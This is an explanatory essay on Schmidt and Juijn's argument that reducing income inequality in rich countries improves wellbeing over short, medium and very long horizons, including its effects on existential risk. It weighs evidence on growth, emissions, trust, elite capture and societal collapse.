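# Schmidt and Juijn on economic inequality, the long-term future and existential risk

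## The question and the authors' framework

Andreas T. Schmidt and Daan Juijn (2023), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that rich countries have reason to make incomes more equal, whether one counts the consequences over the next fifty years, the next thousand, or the whole human future. Their case for the two shorter periods rests on fairly ordinary social science about income, growth and carbon emissions. For the long run, they suggest that unequal societies may be worse at avoiding catastrophes that would end human history, and more likely to fix bad values in place for a very long time. They call this long-run argument speculative and its conclusion preliminary.

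Schmidt is a professor of moral and political philosophy. The University of Groningen's *Members* page lists him as director of its Centre for Philosophy, Politics and Economics and mentions a book in progress on political philosophy and humanity's very long-term future. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Daan Juijn* page, Juijn studied mathematics and philosophy, worked on climate policy at a Dutch think tank, moved to the Dutch economics ministry, and now researches AI policy.

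Schmidt and Juijn (2021) released the first version of their paper in May 2021 as a Global Priorities Institute working paper. From 2018 to July 2025, the institute, an Oxford research centre, studied how people can do the most good; neither author was on its staff. The journal *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published a revised version under the same title, online in 2023 and in print in volume 23, issue 1 (Schmidt and Juijn 2024).

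### The gap

Many philosophers object to inequality in itself, as unfair or as a source of domination. Instrumental arguments against inequality are based on its effects. The best-known example comes from utilitarianism, which holds that the right policy is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. A thousand euros does more for a poor household than for a rich one, so transferring money from rich to poor raises the total. Such arguments are usually about how to distribute a given sum of income at a single point in time.

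But the distribution of income today also affects how much there will be to distribute later. The economist Tyler Cowen holds that growth should take priority because it compounds. If equality slowed growth even slightly, the losses could outweigh its immediate benefits over a few centuries. Equality might also bring benefits that take time to appear, such as better political institutions. So it isn't obvious whether equality helps or harms in the long run. Schmidt and Juijn found surprisingly little work on this question, and none in philosophy that connected economic inequality to the risk of human extinction.

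Another reason Schmidt and Juijn argue from inequality's effects is that someone who sees nothing wrong with inequality in itself may still care whether it makes people less happy or extinction more likely.

In later related work, researchers at the World Inequality Lab used income and wealth series going back to 1800 to revisit how equality and development go together (*Equality and Development*, WID.world, 2025). Those series come closer to covering the medium term than most data do. *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* (2025) argues that governments should treat reducing inequality as a central priority in its own right, without assuming that poverty reduction or formal equality of opportunity will achieve it.

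### What the authors compare

Schmidt and Juijn consider inequality in disposable income, meaning what households have after taxes and transfers, among people in the same rich country. "Rich" means roughly the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. Schmidt and Juijn ask whether a typical OECD country, as it actually is, would do better with somewhat less inequality, other things equal, such as a fall in its Gini coefficient from 33 to 32.

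Schmidt and Juijn set aside inequality between countries and across the world as a whole, partly because most policy is national and partly because the domestic data are better. They mostly set aside wealth because most of the research concerns income. They don't look for the best level of inequality or ask whether perfect equality would be desirable. Nor do they ask whether reducing inequality is the most effective way to improve the long-term future, so they don't settle whether a philanthropist should choose this cause or pandemic preparedness.

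Schmidt and Juijn also don't discuss how to reduce inequality, which they call a serious limitation. They argue that whether a reduction is desirable and how to bring it about are separate questions, and that the second is only worth asking if the answer to the first is yes. This is reasonable up to a point, but the effects of a reduction depend partly on the method. A wage subsidy for the bottom 40% and a steep tax on the top 1% might change the Gini coefficient by the same amount but have quite different effects on growth, public trust and the budget. No government can reduce inequality while keeping everything else equal. Schmidt and Juijn accept that each egalitarian policy therefore still needs its own assessment. They also admit to relaxing the "other things equal" condition at one point, where they count the public commitment to equality that low-inequality countries tend to have as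 a benefit of low inequality.

### Instrumentalism

Schmidt and Juijn base their assessment on a moral principle they call Instrumentalism. Under this principle, a government has "strong pro tanto reason" to choose whichever of two policies has the higher expected total wellbeing over the period in question. Let W(A, T) be the total wellbeing of everyone during period T if the government adopts policy A. The government then has reason to prefer A to B whenever E[W(A, T)] > E[W(B, T)].

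A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something, but other reasons can outweigh it. An all-things-considered reason is what remains after weighing all of them. The expectation is relative to the evidence available when the government decides, so a policy that turns out badly through bad luck may still have been the right choice. "Policy" includes tax codes, healthcare systems and electoral rules. The principle only compares options and does not require the government to choose the best one.

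The framework adds up everyone's wellbeing, which commits it to the total view in population ethics, on which an additional happy life makes the world better. This commitment hardly matters over fifty years but matters enormously over the whole future, because on the total view extinction means losing the wellbeing of everyone who would otherwise have lived.

The two versions differ slightly on what wellbeing is. The 2021 principle refers to "experience well-being", meaning how people feel from moment to moment. The published principle refers simply to wellbeing, and Schmidt and Juijn stay mostly neutral on whether that consists of mental states, people's own judgement of their lives, satisfied preferences, or objective goods such as knowledge and achievement.

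### Three periods, and the discount rates they replaced

In the published article, Schmidt and Juijn define the short term as the next 50 years, the medium term as the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the long term as all of time. Each period contains the shorter ones. When assessing a period, they give full weight to wellbeing within it and ignore any outside it.

The 2021 version used discount rates for the same purpose. Discounting wellbeing makes a unit of it worth less the later someone enjoys it. At rate r, a unit enjoyed t years from now has a present value of e^(−rt). Schmidt and Juijn used 5% for the short term, 0.2% for the medium term and zero for the long term.

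| Discount rate | Value now of one unit in 50 years | In 100 years | In 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (short term) | 0.08 | 0.007 | almost nothing |
| 0.2% (medium term) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0% (long term) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At an annual discount rate of 5%, wellbeing fifty years from now counts about a twelfth as much as wellbeing today. At 0.2%, it counts nine tenths as much, and one can ignore most effects only after about 5,000 years.

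Schmidt and Juijn used the positive discount rates only to pick out a stretch of time, and never endorsed them. Most philosophers reject discounting wellbeing itself, since even a tiny rate, given enough time, permits sacrificing millions of future lives to spare someone a headache today. Schmidt and Juijn say in a note to the published article that using discounting instead of fixed periods would not change the argument. This is mostly right. If wellbeing flows at a constant rate, a 5% discount rate puts about 92% of the total weight on the first 50 years, and a 0.2% rate puts about 86% on the first 1,000. Fixed periods are easier to follow and avoid a method that Schmidt and Juijn think is wrong.

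### Terms for the very long run

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. In its strong form, nothing about what people do now matters more than how it affects the far future, as Thornley explains in *Summary*, a digest of the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's case for that form. In the weak form, this effect is one key priority among others in at least some decisions. Suppose a defence policy saves money this decade but slightly raises the chance of a nuclear war that nobody survives. A strong longtermist would treat the added risk as decisive, while a weak longtermist would give it heavy weight. The 2021 paper worked with something close to the strong form. The published paper distinguishes the two forms and stays neutral between them, which it can do because Instrumentalism gives only pro tanto reasons.

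There are two ways to affect a future that long, and a simple product separates them. Leaving aside whatever value there is in a future that ends early,

E[V] = P(survival) × E[V | survival].

In the published article, existential risk mainly concerns the first factor, as with an engineered pandemic that kills everyone. Trajectory change concerns the second factor. It is a lasting change in how good the future is, given that there is one. Schmidt and Juijn's example is runaway climate change that leaves people paying for floods and failed harvests for as long as anyone can foresee. Improving either factor can add the same expected value. If the chance of survival is 80%, raising it to 81% is worth as much as making the surviving future 1.25% better.

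Other writers define existential risk more broadly. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security* explains that this could also mean an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. The 2021 paper used a similarly broad definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. So a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild is an existential catastrophe for Ord and Bostrom, while the published article discusses it under trajectory change. The choice of definition makes no substantive moral difference, but it affects how one reads the estimates. Schmidt and Juijn report that figures of 10% to 20% for an existential catastrophe by the end of the century are not uncommon, and Ord's estimate covers the broader category.

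A risk factor, in Ord's sense, raises the total existential risk without being the catastrophe itself. His standard example is war between great powers, which might kill far fewer than everyone but still make a nuclear exchange or the release of a bioweapon more likely. Similarly, doctors count smoking as a cause of ill health, although it kills through cancer or heart disease. If inequality affects the risk of extinction at all, it does so indirectly, as a risk factor.

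EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines value lock-in as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future. Schmidt and Juijn require only that bad values might persist for a long time. Their example is an authoritarian government that uses artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to entrench its power. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), compares lock-in to molten glass, which can be shaped while hot but then sets in whatever shape it has.

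Lock-in is also the most visible addition to the published version. The long-term sections of the 2021 paper don't mention it. The 2023 article cites MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which came out in 2022, and adds the idea in a handful of places. One sentence in the 2021 paper ended with the hope that a culture of solidarity "could help reduce existential risk", and the published version adds the hope of lowering the risk of negative value lock-in. The abstract changed to match, with the long-run case now holding "primarily because" inequality could increase existential risk, rather than just "because". These are small edits to an existing argument, and the article offers no separate evidence for lock-in.

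### The argument in premises

Written out step by step, the case runs as follows.

1. Of two policies, a government has strong though not decisive reason to choose the one with the higher expected total wellbeing over the relevant period.
2. Over the next 50 years, somewhat lower income inequality in an OECD country raises expected total wellbeing, mainly because extra income does more for people who have less.
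3. Over 500 to 1,000 years it does so too. Inequality tends to perpetuate itself, and neither slower growth nor higher emissions is likely to cancel the gain from reducing it.
4. Most expected value lies in the very long-term future, extinction would be very bad in expectation, and some present policies change the value of that future in a direction people can reasonably estimate.
5. Higher inequality probably raises existential risk. It adds to emissions. It weakens institutions, through lost trust and through elite capture, in which a wealthy or well-organised minority controls public bodies for its own benefit. It feeds polarisation and conflict. And it hinders differential progress, the advance of wisdom, safety and institutions ahead of dangerous technology.
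6. Higher inequality probably also makes bad long-term trajectories more likely, including the lock-in of bad values.
7. Nothing on the other side outweighs premises 5 and 6. The main candidates are that equality might speed up growth and with it dangerous technology, and that rich people might be unusually patient or generous towards the far future.
8. So, whichever period one chooses, rich countries have pro tanto reason to reduce income inequality.
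9. Nearly all moral theories give some weight to total wellbeing, or at least to humanity's survival.
10. So most consequentialists, who judge policies by their results, have all-things-considered reason to favour less inequality, and most other people have at least a weighty pro tanto reason.

Step 8 contains three conclusions that can be accepted or rejected separately. Someone who finds premise 5 fanciful can still accept the fifty-year case, which needs only premises 1 and 2. Step 10 is harder to accept without premise 5, because its case to people who aren't consequentialists depends largely on how much is at stake in the far future, and so on premises 4 to 7.

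Premise 5 needs particular care because of how Schmidt and Juijn support it. They describe their method as broadly Bayesian, meaning that evidence too weak to establish anything by itself can still shift one's confidence a little, and several small shifts in the same direction add up. There is no obvious alternative for a question that nobody can test by experiment. But the shifts add up fully only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and these overlap. A country that does badly on trust, institutional quality or polarisation often does badly on the others for the same reasons.

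Premise 1 is also odd because, as worded, it implies that a government has *strong* reason to pick the better policy however small the difference in expected wellbeing. Premises 5 to 7 specify only the direction of an effect, so an effect on extinction risk of one in a trillion would satisfy them. This doesn't matter when two policies are otherwise identical, since any advantage is enough to break a tie. But when greater equality requires giving up something else of value, the strength of the reason must depend on the size of the effect, and Schmidt and Juijn don't estimate how much a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient would change the risk.

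## Effects on wellbeing, growth and climate

### What a transfer does for life satisfaction

The fifty-year case starts from diminishing marginal utility: an extra dollar does less for people the more they already have. Schmidt and Juijn take their figure from the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that a doubling of household income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points in life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The rise is the same from $10,000 to $20,000 as from $80,000 to $160,000. With y for income,

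life satisfaction = constant + 0.3 × log₂(y).

Suppose a government moves $1,000 from someone on $80,000 to someone on $10,000. The first person loses 0.3 × log₂(80/79), or about 0.005 points. The second gains 0.3 × log₂(11/10), or about 0.041. The transfer would break even if only $127 of the $1,000 arrived. Most real redistribution spans a narrower gap. Between people on $60,000 and $30,000, the loss is about 0.007 points and the gain 0.014, so roughly half the money has to arrive for the transfer to break even.

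This argument depends on little more than the curve bending. If half of the 0.3 arises because happy and healthy people earn more, the gain and the loss both halve and their ratio stays the same. Schmidt and Juijn also suggest that their estimate may be conservative, partly because income is linked more weakly to people's moment-to-moment feelings than to their life satisfaction. That doesn't follow, because a weaker link shrinks the benefit to the poor along with the loss to the rich. It would be different if extra income made no difference to how the rich feel. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported this for incomes above about $70,000, but Matthew Killingsworth later found no such ceiling when he asked people how they felt in real time.

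The ratio also doesn't measure the total effect. A common approximation is that incomes are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. Under this approximation, a fall in the Gini coefficient from 33 to 32, with average income unchanged, raises average life satisfaction by about 0.005 points. In a country of 50 million people, that is equivalent to raising the life satisfaction of 250,000 people by a full point. This gain is well worth having, but small enough that side effects could outweigh it.

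### Whether inequality itself makes people unhappy

Schmidt and Juijn also claim that people in unequal rich countries are less satisfied than people with the same income elsewhere. They cite Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues, who found that lower-income respondents were less happy when inequality was higher. Perceived unfairness and lack of trust explained this link better than household income did. In some poorer countries the pattern seems to reverse, perhaps because seeing others get ahead gives people hope. For rich countries, Schmidt and Juijn think it is safe to assume that the overall effect is negative.

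That assumption now looks doubtful. In November 2025 *Nature* published a meta-analysis by the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and colleagues, which pools the results of earlier studies. Sommet had begun the research convinced by *The Spirit Level*, Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett's book on the harms of inequality. According to LIVES Centre's *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), an account from Sommet's own institute, the team combined 168 studies with more than 11 million participants and found an average effect equivalent to zero. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect of any practical size. The team also tried 1,536 alternative statistical models and repeated the analysis on the Gallup World Poll, which covers more than 150 countries.

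Before correction, studies did show a link between inequality and mental health. The team, in a summary quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026), attributes this link to publication bias. They found that small, noisy studies with large effects were over-represented, and that the link nearly disappeared after a correction.

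A worldwide average could still hide an effect in rich countries, the only ones at issue here. Sommet and Elliot (2022) looked for one in the United States in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*. They matched county Gini coefficients to more than 13,000 responses from a long-running national survey, also used panels that followed the same people over time, and again found effects equivalent to zero. Ngamaba, Panagioti and Armitage (2017), in *Income inequality and subjective well-being*, reviewed earlier research that had found positive, null and negative results.

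Context seems to matter more than the average effect. In the 2025 meta-analysis, inequality was associated with lower wellbeing where inflation was high, slightly higher wellbeing where inflation was low, and worse mental health in poorer populations. *Mind the gap* (2025), a study of 71 countries, found that perceived inequality predicted wellbeing better than measured inequality did. The unfairness mechanism may therefore be real, but if so, a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient helps only if people notice it.

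These findings don't contradict diminishing marginal utility. As Conversable Economist points out, the meta-analysis tests whether inequality makes people worse off, and poverty can still do so at any level of inequality. Diminishing marginal utility would also be hard to detect in comparisons between societies, because on the lognormal assumption it implies that a ten-point difference in the Gini coefficient changes average life satisfaction by only about 0.05 points. Sommet advises concentrating on absolute poverty instead of relative gaps. The two aims overlap, since raising the lowest incomes also lowers the Gini coefficient. But policymakers can no longer assume that reducing only top incomes will make everyone else feel better.

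### Cowen's objection

Schmidt and Juijn extend the case for reducing inequality to 500 or 1,000 years by arguing that inequality perpetuates itself. The rich can use political influence to protect their position, people get used to large gaps, and unequal countries tend to have less social mobility. Reducing inequality today therefore makes later generations somewhat more equal too. If there are no opposing effects, these repeated short-term gains are enough to favour reducing inequality.

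Tyler Cowen objects that the effect on growth might work in the opposite direction. He calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Schmidt and Juijn illustrate the point with two countries that grow at 3% and 4% a year, and assume that each doubling of GDP adds 0.1 points to average wellbeing. They use a lower figure than the 0.3 above partly because economists still dispute how much happier countries get as they get richer. After 500 years the slower country has doubled its income 21.3 times and the faster one 28.3 times, so the gap in wellbeing is 0.70 points. Schmidt and Juijn overstate this gap when they say it "approaches one whole point", which would take about 717 years to reach. The error doesn't affect their argument, and 500 years of steady growth is unrealistic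 anyway, since even at 3% incomes would end up 2.6 million times higher than today.

The same assumptions make Cowen's objection more serious than Schmidt and Juijn acknowledge. A loss of 0.14 percentage points of annual growth would, over fifty years, cancel the gain of 0.005 points from a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient. Over 500 years, a loss of 0.014 percentage points would be enough, and economists could not detect an effect that small. Finding no evidence that equality harms growth is therefore not enough to support the medium-term case, which depends on whether equality is expected to speed growth up or slow it down.

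Theory alone doesn't settle whether inequality slows economic growth or speeds it up. Inequality may slow growth by weakening institutions and trust, by leaving poor families unable to invest in education, or by shrinking the middle class whose spending supports domestic firms. It may speed growth up by rewarding effort and risk-taking, and by giving more income to rich people, who save a larger share of it and so fund more investment.

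Schmidt and Juijn rely mainly on one empirical study, Federico Cingano's *Trends in Income Inequality and its Impact on Economic Growth* (2014), which used thirty years of harmonised data from OECD countries to estimate how inequality affects later growth. A Gini coefficient one point lower was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year, and the effect was the same size at low and high levels of inequality. The gap between the bottom 40% and everyone else slowed growth, apparently because poorer families invested less in education. Cingano found no evidence that the very rich pulling further ahead harmed growth.

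The figure varies slightly between sources. OECD's *Focus on Inequality and Growth* (2014) estimates that a three-point rise in inequality lowers growth by 0.35 percentage points a year for 25 years, or about 0.12 per point. World Economic Forum (2015), reporting a later OECD analysis of 31 countries, again gives 0.15 per point. It also reports that 19 core members would have grown by 33% instead of 28% between 1990 and 2010 if inequality had not risen after 1985.

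There is reason to be wary of these large effects. In the two decades of studies that Cingano reviewed, positive and negative results were about equally common. Much of that work used an unreliable dataset, which is a reason to prefer Cingano's study, but its thirty-odd countries are still a small sample, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that growth affects inequality or that something else drives both. Thirty years of data also can't show whether an effect would last five hundred years.

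Newer evidence from WID.world's historical series shows a strong positive long-run association between equality and productivity, though equality may not be the cause. The proposed explanation is that social-democratic institutions, with wider access to education, public services and the vote, produced both. If so, a government that cuts inequality by building such institutions might see similar growth, but it shouldn't expect this if it cuts inequality in some other way.

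Schmidt and Juijn conclude only that equality is more likely to raise growth than to lower it in rich countries. That is a fair reading, and the expected benefit can still be large. Someone who gives 60% credence to a gain of 0.15 percentage points and 40% to an equal loss expects a gain of 0.03 points, about twice what is needed to match the direct benefit of redistribution over 500 years. But most of the medium-term case would then rest on growth, and it holds much less clearly for policies that only tax the top than for those that raise the incomes of the bottom 40%.

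### Whether growth makes humanity safer

If equality speeds up growth and growth makes extinction more likely, the long-term case for equality is weaker. Schmidt and Juijn see ways growth could raise or lower the risk. Faster growth brings dangerous technologies sooner, leaves less time to make them safe, and lets more countries afford things like nuclear weapons. But rich countries can pay for vaccines and clean energy, and fewer of their people die in natural disasters. Growth may also help people settle other planets sooner, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. Schmidt and Juijn give the most weight to a political argument. People can gain by cooperating in a growing economy, but in a stagnant one they mostly gain at each other's expense, which makes conflict more likely.

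They also cite early models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which inventors can work on ordinary technology or on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how the models differ. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for the same inventors but isn't bad in itself. In Aschenbrenner's, a larger economy faces more danger each year, but faster growth can still be worthwhile because people sooner become rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

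Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, have since rebuilt the argument. In their simplest model, the annual risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. They call this state risk. Humanity passes through each level once, and the danger at each level depends on how long it stays there. Adding up over all levels gives the cumulative risk X:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA, and P(survival) = e^(−X).

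Faster progress lowers X by increasing dA/dt. This holds even if the next few technologies are more dangerous than today's, because humanity would have had to pass through them anyway and now does so more quickly. If progress stops permanently, any constant annual risk, however small, eventually kills everyone. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up does not change that, though a permanent one can sometimes make X finite.

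Why would the risk ever fall? Trammell and Aschenbrenner let a planner give up some consumption for safety. Consumption is C = A·x, where x is the share of potential output that people consume, and the annual risk is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Technology makes the world more dangerous unless someone acts (α > 0), but a richer society can keep its old standard of living, spend the surplus on safety and become safer (β > α). At first, people are poor enough that consuming everything is the best choice, and risk rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so x falls, which reduces risk. This rise and fall in risk is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as countries develop.

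The hump comes down fast enough for long-run survival only if the marginal utility of consumption falls fast enough. The parameter γ measures how fast it falls, and it must be greater than 1. Logarithmic utility, the curve behind the 0.3 points per doubling, has γ = 1, which makes catastrophe certain in this model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a value from the macroeconomic literature. Schmidt and Juijn mention in a note that Richard Layard and colleagues also found a value above 1. They cite this finding because it strengthens the case for redistribution, but it would also matter a good deal for long-run survival.

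In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, an annual risk of 0.1% today gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If equality permanently raised growth from 2% to 2.15% a year, in line with Cingano's estimate, humanity would spend about 7% less time at each level of technology, and its chance of survival would rise to about 67%. But this would require faster progress at the world's technological frontier. A country that educates its poorer citizens better may mostly be catching up with what others already know, in which case the effect on global risk would be far smaller.

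The result can fail in several ways. One is that the danger may come from developing new technologies rather than from having them, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If annual risk varies with the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, then without any policy response, faster growth lowers total risk when ζ is below 1, has no effect when ζ equals 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. When ζ equals 1, each advance carries the same risk however quickly it comes. Good safety policy widens the range in which a brief speed-up helps, up to ζ = 1 + β/(γ − 1), but partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but not of protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

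In a revision under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that growth can be too fast if hurrying makes experiments disproportionately dangerous, but that some growth is still safer than none as long as existing technology carries any risk.

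Speeding up some things and not others can also backfire. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves over time, whatever the pace of technology. Let δ = A/(1 + t)². If A grows like the square root of t, humanity may survive. If A grows faster than t, catastrophe is certain. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a milder version of this tension for AI, in which slower research means more months of danger at each level of capability but also more months for safety knowledge to build up before the next.

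And governments may not act like the planner. A participant in a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a failure to coordinate could prevent the turn towards safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy would reverse their result. Whether growth reduces existential risk therefore depends heavily on how well governments cooperate, and Schmidt and Juijn are right to leave the question open. They add that growth and dangerous technology do not always advance together. A new cold war would probably slow trade and growth while speeding up weapons research.

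### Emissions

Growth is also a concern because richer economies tend to emit more carbon. Schmidt and Juijn respond with studies that compare countries' inequality and emissions after controlling for GDP. The earliest found that more unequal countries emitted less, and a later one found no significant link. Studies published between 2012 and 2016, using larger datasets, found that higher inequality is still associated with lower emissions in poor countries, but has become associated with higher emissions in rich countries in recent decades.

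Nicole Grunewald and colleagues explain why inequality may lower emissions in poor countries. Many people there burn hardly any fossil fuel, so when their incomes rise they buy a first car or start using more power, and national emissions go up. In rich countries almost everyone already lives that way. Schmidt and Juijn suggest that inequality in these countries may raise emissions because people work longer hours and buy more to keep up with richer people. It may also erode the trust that environmental movements need, and give polluting industries more power to block regulation.

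These studies control for GDP, so they show that a more equal rich country emits less than an equally rich but less equal one. But if equality also makes the country richer, as Schmidt and Juijn think likely, the extra output would raise emissions. They don't compare the sizes of these two effects, so the net effect is unclear. The evidence does support their more modest suggestion that growth from raising the incomes of the bottom 40% may be cleaner than growth from other sources.

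In the medium term, higher emissions mean more illness, flooding and food shortages. In the very long term, Schmidt and Juijn see climate change as both a direct existential threat and a risk factor for other catastrophes. They think it is probably not the largest existential risk, but nobody can rule out extreme warming. Droughts can also lead countries to fight over fresh water, and people fleeing places that have become unliveable can strain the politics of the countries they reach. Either could make a nuclear war more likely.

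Lowering a single rich country's Gini coefficient by a point could affect the risk of war through climate change only by a long chain of steps. Once growth is included, the country's emissions could rise or fall. The country also emits only a fraction of the world's carbon, and it is hard to quantify how much slightly less warming would reduce war. Two of the suggested links between inequality and emissions also depend on trust and the political power of the rich, which Schmidt and Juijn count again as separate dangers.

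## How inequality could raise existential risk through institutions, conflict and values

Governments provide most protection against catastrophe, because markets supply too little disease surveillance, arms control and research on rare disasters. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps against all infections, including new ones, while handwashing protects against only some. If inequality weakens institutions, it could therefore raise many risks at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

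### Trust, public goods and disaster deaths

Inequality might raise existential risk by lowering trust. People in unequal countries tend to trust each other less. Where trust is low, governments find it harder to provide public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Some of the measures that would reduce existential risk are public goods. The data linking inequality to trust, and trust to public goods, are mostly correlations. Inequality may erode trust, but trust may also reduce inequality by making people readier to share. The link from public goods to existential risk is an inference, since there are no past human extinctions to study.

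Effects also tend to shrink along a chain like this. For example, if each step passed on 30% of the change in the step before, three steps would pass on less than 3% (0.3³ = 0.027).

A 2005 study of natural disasters by the economist Matthew Kahn comes closest to testing the whole chain. Kahn found that more equal countries had significantly lower death rates in disasters after controlling for GDP. Schmidt and Juijn call this "somewhat indicative" of how well societies would withstand much larger catastrophes. The analogy is loose, though. A country hit by an earthquake can get help from its neighbours, while a global pandemic may leave no unaffected neighbour to ask. The response matters most in an earthquake because nobody can prevent one, whereas most of the safety from an engineered virus would come from making sure that nobody releases it.

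The finding may also not hold for rich countries. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (2026) reports that inequality within countries makes disasters worse in regions with low and medium levels of development, which leaves out most of the OECD. People in less developed regions were also 8.2 times as likely to die in storms as people in the most developed ones (95% confidence interval about 2 to 23). In a rich country, reducing inequality by one point may do little to reduce disaster deaths.

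### The history of collapse

Florian Jehn, who studies global catastrophes, has since made a similar argument that draws more on history. *Inequality's contribution to global catastrophic risk*, a preprint that Jehn (2026) announced in March, brings together research on past collapses and modern disasters. It describes two ways inequality adds to the risk. First, inequality destroys trust and the sharing of information, which makes collective action harder in any society. Second, it damages democracies, which have far lower death tolls in current disasters, especially when their inequality is low, and which seem to invest most in preventing global catastrophes.

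The preprint synthesizes existing studies, so it isn't a new test of them. It also covers more than extinction, since a global catastrophe can leave most people alive. The abstract's conclusion that redistributing wealth is "necessary to avoid the worst catastrophes" goes well beyond this evidence, because other measures might be enough even if inequality is a risk factor.

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses archaeology, genetics and written records to make the historical case at greater length in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse*. The book covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, according to a press article reposted as *Self-Termination The Likely Outcome For "Goliath" Societies Where Inequality Reigns* (2025). *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025) summarises Kemp's theory that small groups gain power where a few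 people control the weapons, leaving is hard, and people depend on something easy to see, store and steal, such as grain. In this account, the rulers extract more and more, and the resulting inequality breeds corruption and rivalry among elites, until a drought or an invasion that the society could once have survived brings it down.

Two of Kemp's findings support the theory fairly directly. More egalitarian societies tended to last longer, and Chinese emperors who extracted less stayed longer on the throne. But the ancient states were unequal in a way that rich countries are not. In a talk summarised in the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025), Kemp said that 28 pre-modern states had on average reached 77% of the maximum possible inequality. The maximum depends on how rich a society is, because even the poorest need enough to survive. If average income is m times subsistence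 and a tiny elite takes everything above subsistence, then

maximum Gini coefficient = 100 × (1 − 1/m).

Where average income is twice subsistence, the maximum Gini coefficient is 50, and 77% of that is about 38. A typical OECD country's Gini coefficient isn't much lower, at around 33, but its average income is so far above subsistence that its maximum is close to 100. The ancient poor lived near starvation, unlike most poor people in rich countries today. If hunger did more damage than inequality itself, these collapses are weak evidence about the effect of lowering a country's Gini coefficient from 33 to 32. And if nearly all the ancient states were close to their maximum, inequality alone can't explain why one fell while its neighbour survived.

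*Self-organized Collapse of Societies* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) starts from historical theories that treat economic inequality as a key reason for instability. Formal models of this kind can show that such a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it brought down real societies.

Kemp also argues that many ordinary people were better off after ancient collapses, partly because they escaped taxes and slavery. Some of this evidence is disputed. A reader replied to Jehn that people may have grown taller after Rome fell because sparser populations had less disease, and that other signs of living standards got worse. Kemp concedes that collapse was not always liberating, and he thinks a modern collapse would be far worse because nuclear weapons exist and nobody lives outside the global economy any more.

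One of Kemp's findings could count against equality. Less extractive states often had smaller armies, so harsher neighbours could conquer them. A country that becomes more equal while its rivals don't may be a better place to live without gaining more influence over the future. Schmidt and Juijn's article does not appear in the preprint's abstract or in these accounts of Kemp's work.

### Elite capture, donors and patience

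Schmidt and Juijn's second route from inequality to weak institutions is elite capture. The rich use their influence to win favours that make them richer still, while public bodies spend less on what everyone needs. Cross-country studies by Alberto Chong and Mark Gradstein, among others, support a link between inequality and worse institutions, with causation probably running both ways. Schmidt and Juijn add that well-organised industries such as oil and weapons tend to have short-term interests, and that companies under pressure from shareholders also lobby with the short term in mind. These points are plausible, but the evidence for them concerns the quality of institutions in general and doesn't show whether captured governments also neglect extinction risk.

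There is some reason to think that the rich might neglect existential risk less than others do. Rich donors pay for a significant share of the work on it, and Schmidt and Juijn give the Open Philanthropy Project as an example. The rich may also discount the future less than other people do, so a government that listened to them might plan further ahead.

In reply to the first point, Schmidt and Juijn argue that philanthropy depends on wealth, whereas they propose reducing income inequality. Big donors would still exist in a country with somewhat more equal incomes.

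This reply weakens their own argument about elite capture. A fortune large enough to fund pandemic research can also fund lobbyists, newspapers and election campaigns, so making incomes more equal may not reduce elite capture if the great fortunes remain. Wealth is also much more unequal than income. *Extreme Inequality as a Threat to Democracy* (2026) cites World Inequality Report figures showing that the top 10% worldwide earn about seven times as much as the bottom half but own almost 40 times as much. Democracy Without Borders reports an expert committee's finding that billionaires' wealth now equals 14.1% of global GDP, up from 2.5% in 1990.

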